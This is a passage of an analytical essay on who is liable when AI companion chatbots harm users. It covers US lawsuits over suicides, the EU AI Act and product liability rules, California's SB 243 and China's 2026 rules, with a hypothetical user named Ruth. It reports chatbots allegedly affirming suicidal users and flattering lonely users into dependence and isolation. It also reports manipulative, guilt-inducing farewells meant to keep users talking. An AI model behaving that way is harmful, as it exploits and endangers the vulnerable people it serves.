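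A chatbot company is most like a product maker, because its employees decide how the system behaves but write none of the replies. Unlike an appliance maker, it also has access to the conversations, which gives it another reason to act. The comparison with a publisher still partly fits some parts of a conversation. If ChatGPT had only summarised what Stoics wrote about death, OpenAI would be much like a publisher of Seneca. But the Habibs allege that ChatGPT kept doing this after Mathias had written about killing himself, and a publisher never learns that a reader is in such danger.

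### How these suits differ from the feed cases

K.G.M.'s lawyers had to separate the effect of a feed's design from the effect of other people's posts. The families suing over chatbots don't face that problem, and Section 230 is a weaker defence against them. But a free-speech defence is harder for them to overcome, because they are suing partly over what the chatbots said.

These cases also have better records. K.G.M. had to rely partly on her own statements about what had harmed her. A user who has died can't make any, but the logs may contain everything he and the chatbot wrote, in order and with dates. An expert could check whether he mentioned suicide before the chatbot did, whether its replies changed as his messages did, and when he stopped writing about his friends. Such logs are far better evidence for studying gradual influence than anything the court had on Miss Allcard, because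 nobody recorded her conversations with Miss Skinner.

The logs still can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. They also omit anything the user didn't type, such as a quarrel at school or a good evening with his sister. Each side can also quote selectively from a long record, so the Raines' lawyers can read the jury the worst replies and OpenAI's can read the advice to seek help.

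Some of the users who died were adults, while the K.G.M. jury had to consider whether the platforms were dangerous to minors. When Conway allowed Garcia's claim about missing warnings, she relied on the allegation that Garcia would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. A 48-year-old has no parent controlling what he uses, so his family would have to show that he would have heeded a warning himself. That would be harder to show if the warning came after months of growing attachment than if it came on the first day.

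### Whether unpredictable replies leave nobody responsible

Nobody at OpenAI or Character Technologies wrote the messages in these suits or could have predicted them word for word. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*, meaning that they do some things for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee its behaviour, but a machine that learns acts on rules that its makers did not write and cannot fully predict.

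In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that companies can be morally responsible anyway. They start by comparing talking to an AI companion to reading a novel, since people can be deeply moved by a character they know isn't real. One woman who had set up ChatGPT as her boyfriend said she did not believe he was real, but "the effects that he has on my life are real".

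They compare chatbot companies with novelists and game developers. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported a rise in suicides among young men. Goethe could not see how each reader was reacting or change the copies already sold. The developers of an online game can watch for harmful patterns and update the game. A chatbot company controls less of the content than either, because each user helps write the story, so it might seem the least responsible.

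The Oxford argument reaches the opposite conclusion in three steps:

1. Someone is responsible for harm that flows from what she makes if a reasonably careful person could have foreseen that kind of harm and taken steps to reduce it.
2. Chatbot companies can foresee kinds of harm, though not particular replies, because they can monitor conversations and because they design chatbots to seem like real companions.
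3. They can also reduce the harm, because they keep control of the system after release and can change it at any time.

As an example of control, Voinea and colleagues mention that Replika's makers cut back erotic role play after its chatbots sexually harassed users. Character Technologies also exercised control in November 2025, when it stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18.

This is a good answer to Matthias for most of what the families allege. His argument requires control over each thing the machine does, but we don't usually require that much control before we blame someone. We blame the owner of an aggressive dog for leaving the gate open, even though she can't predict whom it will bite or when. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the 700 million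 weekly users the plaintiffs cite, that is about a million people a week. With such figures, OpenAI can't call this kind of harm unforeseeable. The figures don't show that ChatGPT made any of these people suicidal. No company could assign an employee to each of them, but OpenAI can change how ChatGPT replies to them.

A company might try to avoid responsibility by not monitoring conversations, since it would then foresee less. This wouldn't work under Voinea and colleagues' standard, which is based on what a careful company could have anticipated. But the standard also pushes companies to read more of what people confide, which reduces privacy even for users who never come to harm.

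The argument is less complete for gradual change. Voinea and colleagues focus on immediate and foreseeable harms and leave longer-term effects on people's imagination, self-image and behaviour to future research. Software that searches for mentions of suicide would have found nothing in most of Ruth's 700 conversations, and perhaps nothing in any of them. To foresee her self-harm, the company would have had to track how its users changed over months. Its managers had figures on how heavy users lost touch with other people, so the argument applies to her isolation. It applies to her self-harm only if the managers should also have known that such isolation puts people at risk.

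Some of Matthias's responsibility gap therefore remains. If a chatbot harms someone in a way that no careful company would have thought to look for, nobody is to blame. Voinea and colleagues accept this when they say that some risks are truly unpredictable. But once the company learns of the first such case, it can foresee more like it.

### Adults who choose a companion

The strongest objection to these suits is that adults may choose their own relationships. People marry badly, join strict religious orders and stay friends with people who flatter them, and the law mostly lets them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. If courts made warm chatbots too risky to sell, all those users would lose something they valued because a few were harmed.

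The objection counts against some of the changes that Voinea and colleagues recommend, such as limiting the system's memory and its use of the first person, because many adults would say those are the features that make a companion worth having. It counts much less against their proposal to interrupt or change a conversation when someone shows signs of crisis. A man who chooses a chatbot as a friend has not chosen to have it agree that he should die, and most people would expect a human friend to object.

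An adult can also base his choices only on what he knows. The states say that OpenAI misled the public about safety. If they prove it, the company can't fully rely on users' choices as a defense when those users believed what it told them. Even an informed choice to use a chatbot covers less of what happens as time passes. A 48-year-old who starts using ChatGPT for work has not agreed to whatever relationship may develop over the next year, although he shares responsibility for continuing it as long as he can still judge how it affects him.

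A jury could therefore reasonably assign Ruth some of the fault for her injuries. Her share should be smaller if the logs show that she told the companion about her despair and it kept agreeing with her, because from then on the company could have recognised a danger that she was becoming less able to see.

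## Statutes that assign responsibility in advance

Jurors who divide the fault for Ruth's injuries have to reconstruct two years of her life. Legislators and regulators can instead tell companies beforehand what they owe every user. The European Union, California and China all have rules that apply to AI companions. These rules differ most in whether they address emotional dependence itself or only its worst results.

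### The EU's ban on manipulative systems

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices outright, including some kinds of manipulation. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains what a regulator has to show. A company breaks the ban if it supplies or uses an AI system that meets three conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
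2. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and she takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
3. Her decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Ruth's case depends on whether the companion's steady agreement was purposefully manipulative, because she could read every reply, so nothing was subliminal, and it didn't pretend to be human. Nobody at the company planned to cut her off from her friends, but the ban could still apply. The Commission thinks it also covers a system that learned manipulative techniques by itself, for instance because training on human feedback rewarded them. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions. Ruth's company had its figures on heavy users and changed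 nothing, so it would struggle to qualify.

The Commission takes an informed decision to require some knowledge of how the system may affect one's own behaviour, and Ruth had none. The regulator has to prove only that the app is capable of impairing decisions in this way, not that she would have kept her savings without it. An experiment on groups of users could therefore be good evidence against the company, even though it can't show what happened to Ruth.

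Regulators normally consider a system's effect on an average member of the group it targets. An app that greatly changes ten users in a thousand and has no effect on the rest might pass that test. However, the Commission lets regulators consider particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised, as it may be when an AI companion remembers what each user confides.

The ban still requires that the person make a decision. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) urged legislators to cover changes in people's preferences as well as their behaviour, because each influences the other. The final text refers only to behaviour. If Ruth had come to hate Martin but never acted on it, her hatred would not have been enough to trigger the ban.

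Article 5 doesn't mention harm that builds up slowly, but the European Commission's *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". A preamble can't create a duty, though courts use it to interpret the articles. The Commission adds that psychological harm may not be apparent at first, and that regulators should consider cumulative effects, how long the harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. This fits Ruth's two years much better than a rule about single messages would.

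The Commission's guidelines describe two similar companion apps. The first uses emotional cues to influence users' "feelings, dispositions, and opinions", which makes them dependent and could lead to suicide or violence. The guidelines give it as an example of psychological harm under the ban. The second also imitates human emotion to keep people engaged, but the ban does not apply because the app is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. An engineer might find no difference between the two designs. A company can therefore be sure that its app is lawful only by studying how the app affects its users, and that study could become the regulator's best evidence.

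Companies aren't responsible for outside events they could not reasonably foresee, such as trouble in a user's private life. The company that makes Ruth's companion would cite her divorce as such an event, but it could hardly claim the divorce was unknown, because she discussed it with the companion for two years.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It would not help Ruth, because the Commission does not count loneliness and grievances that anybody might have as vulnerabilities under this ban. A 15-year-old would have a stronger case, since the regulator would not have to show that the app impaired her ability to make an informed decision.

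Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce them since August 2025. About a year after the bans began, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no regulator had announced any action. This reading of Article 5 relies on guidelines that are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. Ruth or Martin could complain to a regulator, but any fine would go to the state.

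### Compensation for defective software in the EU

To get compensation, people harmed by an app would need the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into their own law, so details will vary. Those harmed by an app released earlier have to rely on the old rules, unless a later change was so substantial that the app counts as a new product.

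American judges have disagreed about whether feeds and chatbots are products. The directive settles the question for the EU by counting software as a product, wherever it runs. But it excludes information, and a company could argue that harmful replies are information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product after a reader followed its printed advice on treating pain with grated horseradish and had a toxic skin reaction. Ruth's lawyer would therefore do better to challenge the memory feature or the engagement target than particular replies.

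The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists the kinds of damage it covers, including personal injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Ruth's self-inflicted injuries could qualify, but the directive excludes purely financial loss, such as her lost savings. Her isolation and new beliefs could qualify only if a doctor diagnosed a condition.

When a companion app adapts to its user, a court applying the directive considers the app's ability to keep learning after its release. The company can't defend itself by showing that the app was safe on launch day if the defect came from later updates or from learning under its control. The directive is compatible with Matthias's argument that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does, because it holds manufacturers liable whether or not they are to blame. They can escape liability if scientific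 and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence.

Ruth would have to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, with help from several rules:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, such as the figures on heavy users. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective.
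- The court also presumes a defect if the app broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury. A breach of the AI Act's ban might count.
- If the app was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Ruth needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

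The company can rebut all of these presumptions. They help a claimant who lacks records more than one whose statistics are weak. If the app caused only one in three cases of self-harm, as in the earlier example, few people would call it the likely cause of Ruth's, and she would still need evidence about her own case.

A court can reduce or refuse her compensation if her own fault contributed to the injury. The company's terms of service can't reduce the sum further, because the directive does not allow manufacturers to exclude liability by contract.

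Martin could receive more under the directive than in California. Anyone injured by a defective product may claim, including people who never used it, and a third party's role in the harm doesn't reduce what the company owes. In the earlier example, a California jury assigned Ruth 75 percent of the fault, so the company owed Martin $275,000 of his $500,000. Under the directive, it would owe him the full amount if national law valued his suffering equally, and would have to try to recover a share from Ruth. But Martin would first have to persuade a judge that the defect caused a deliberate attack, which many judges would doubt.

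### California's rules on suicide and self-harm

California's governor signed the first version of the state's companion chatbot law in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it is artificial.

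An operator's main duty is to maintain a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to anyone without one. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

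The law does not require anyone to detect or respond to emotional dependence, although the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243* (2025), describes the bill as an answer to emotional manipulation. An early draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging users to talk more, but legislators removed that requirement and replaced outside audits with self-reporting. A later analysis by the Legislature reports that the bill lost some support because of its amendments.

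Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If Ruth wrote that she wanted to hurt herself and the companion carried on without referring her to anyone, she has a good claim. If she never mentioned it, even a working protocol would not have been triggered, but she could still sue for negligence because the law leaves other claims intact.

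### China's duty to respond to dependence

Of these rules, only China's directly require a company to act on emotional dependence. They took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), contains the full text. The rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and study tools are exempt unless they also offer such interaction.

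Article 8 forbids providers from flattering users so much that they become dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. This is close to what happened to Ruth over two years. The article also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their interests. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal to replace social contact or create dependence. Ruth's provider could reply that its only goal was conversation, so Article 8 would be more useful against it.

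When a provider finds signs of excessive dependence, it must remind the user, with a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that an AI wrote the replies. This would help Ruth little, since she knew it was an AI from the first evening. All users must also get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, but if Ruth talked to her companion for 90 minutes a night, she could go all 700 evenings without seeing one. The duty to let people leave is more useful. A provider may not keep users from leaving by continuing the conversation, so the guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded would be illegal.

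When providers discover that a user is clearly in danger of self-harm, or has suffered or is about to suffer a major loss of property, they must offer help and contact her guardian or emergency contact. The drafters may have been thinking of fraud, and the commune would deny that a voluntary gift is a loss. But if the rule covers gifts, and if Ruth had told the companion what she was planning, the provider could have been required to offer her help before she paid and to alert her emergency contact, who might well have been the friend she had dropped.

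If no other law sets a penalty, the fine for violations that harm someone's life or health is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, at most about $28,000. An order to suspend new registrations or close the service would hurt a large company more. The rules give Ruth no right to compensation, so she would have to sue under China's general civil law.

The table shows how far each law would apply if Ruth lived in its jurisdiction and the company released the app after the law took effect.

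| Law | The gift | The self-harm | The attack on Martin | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Possibly, since financial harm counts | Yes, if the app was manipulative | Possibly, since harm to others counts | Fine |
| EU product liability directive | No | Yes, less a deduction for her fault | Yes, if the defect caused it | Compensation |
| California, SB 243 | No | Yes, if she revealed the danger and got no referral | Hardly | Compensation |
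| China's 2026 rules | Yes, if a gift counts as a loss or the company manipulated her | Yes | Only through the general bans | Fine or suspension |

Martin has one possible claim in California, but it is unlikely to succeed. If the company had no suicide protocol, its chatbot should not have been talking to Ruth, and he could argue that his injury resulted from that violation. A judge would probably answer that the protocol is meant to prevent suicides, not assaults.

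### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

These laws place most duties on providers. One justification comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should hold liable whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take precautions, which minimizes the combined cost of accidents and prevention.

Suppose a company has a million heavy users, and its design leads to 50 serious injuries a year that cost $100,000 each. A better design would prevent 40 of them, saving $4 million, and would cost $2 million in engineering and lost revenue. Users could prevent the same 40 injuries by tracking how the app was changing their choices, but if that took just $20 worth of each user's time, it would cost $20 million. The company should therefore have the duty to prevent these injuries.

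Gradual change strengthens the argument, because Ruth may never have understood the danger at a time when she could easily stop. The company had already watched other people reach their twentieth month before she started. The Commission applies a similar idea to firms that share responsibility for a system, and expects each to take the measures for which it is "best placed". For example, a model supplier can reduce flattery in the model, but only the companion company can see how long Ruth talks every night.

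The argument is weaker when applied to Ruth's gift. She knew how much money she had, and the company perhaps didn't. The commune could easily have insisted that she see a lawyer first, which is roughly what the law of undue influence encourages. The argument also doesn't depend on blame, so a company can be the right party to bear a duty even if it has done nothing wrong.

### Companies as information fiduciaries

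The other justification is based on trust. A *fiduciary* is someone, such as a lawyer or a doctor, who must put a client's interests first because the client depends on them and can't easily check their work. In a 2016 article, the law professor Jack Balkin used the term *information fiduciaries* for online companies that collect sensitive personal data. He argued that these companies owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor's, and may not use what they learn about users against them.

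Balkin's idea fits AI companions better than the social media and search companies he mainly had in mind. Ruth confided every evening in a companion that the company invited her to treat as a friend. A company with a duty of loyalty could still charge her, as a doctor does, but it couldn't use what she confided to keep her talking when it knew the conversations were isolating her.

Lina Khan and David Pozen, two other law professors, objected in 2019 that the directors of such companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit when users stay online. A doctor also earns more from patients who keep coming back, but he can lose his licence for keeping them ill. Khan and Pozen doubted that a vague duty of loyalty would do much to restrain companies that make their money from users' attention, and feared that it might distract legislators from changing that business model.

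A fiduciary duty is also owed to the client. It would cover Ruth's self-harm and perhaps her gift, but not Martin, who never trusted the company with anything. *Tarasoff* gave therapists a duty to protect third parties, but only as an exception. The cheapest-prevention rule covers Martin without an exception because it counts injuries to everybody. None of the four laws in the table adopts the fiduciary model outright, though China's ban on exploiting dependence comes close to a duty of loyalty.

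### Paternalism

Many adults want a warm AI companion, and some may want to depend on one. Interfering with that choice for their own good is paternalistic. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares American rules with an earlier draft of China's. It describes the American approach as leaving users to decide how close an artificial relationship becomes and to bear the consequences, with the law intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. It describes the Chinese approach as treating users as vulnerable and trying to protect their ties to other people.

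John Stuart Mill opposed paternalism, but he allowed an official to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. The man doesn't want to fall into the river, so stopping him doesn't go against his real wishes. Mill thought that once the man knows about the danger, he should normally be free to cross. On this view, a company should have to tell users in the first month what happens to heavy users, and someone who then keeps using the system has made her choice. But the danger of a bridge doesn't affect the judgment of the man deciding whether to cross, whereas Ruth may have become less able to weigh the warning as the risk grew. Mill's argument therefore supports early warnings much better than late ones.

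The objection is also stronger against some duties than others. Forbidding a company to obstruct users who want to leave takes nothing from those users. Phoning an emergency contact because an adult wants to give away her money is a serious intrusion, and if she is thinking clearly, the money is hers to give. China's rule on dependence falls between these two. It concerns damage to real relationships, which leaves an odd gap, because a housebound widower whose friends have all died has none for the app to damage. He may be as dependent as Ruth was, but it is harder to say what the company has taken from him.

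### Surveillance, free speech and vague standards

A company must detect dependence before it can respond to it. Suppose that 5 percent of an app's 10 million users are dependent, and that software correctly classifies 90 percent of both dependent and non-dependent users. It would flag 450,000 dependent people and 950,000 others, so about two-thirds of the alerts would be wrong. Those errors matter little if an alert only triggers a pop-up, but they matter a great deal if the company calls a user's sister. A record of who is lonely or despairing could also help advertisers manipulate those people. China's rules limit the use of sensitive conversations for training and let users delete their history, but the company must still monitor users' moods. California's law requires less monitoring because its protocol responds to what a user expresses.

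In the United States, free speech is the bigger obstacle. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in *SB 243*, its analysis of the bill, that courts had already blocked two related state laws while lawsuits against them continued. Judges usually accept rules that make a business disclose plain facts, such as that a chatbot is artificial. A ban on excessive flattery would be much harder to defend because it depends on what the replies say. Such bans also warrant caution because an official who can decide which influences on a person are unhealthy may use that power beyond companion chatbots. The same article of China's rules that protects users from manufactured dependence also forbids content that conflicts with "core socialist values".

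Companies also complain that they can't tell what the laws require. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that people may disagree about whether repeated conversations amount to a "sustained" relationship under California's law. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Chinese rules for defining terms unclearly and leaving it uncertain which firms they bind. They want the rules to consider a user's mental state as well as age, and to separate the duties of direct and indirect providers.

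But a company can easily follow an exact rule without protecting anyone, and the two-hour reminder would not have protected Ruth. A vague ban on creating dependence covers her case, but the company might not learn how much dependence is too much until it is in court. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to measure how their heavy users' lives change over a year or two and publish the results. China already requires large providers to assess the safety of their services and report to regulators, including on how long people use them. Public reports would have given Ruth and the friend who warned her the figures that the managers kept to themselves.
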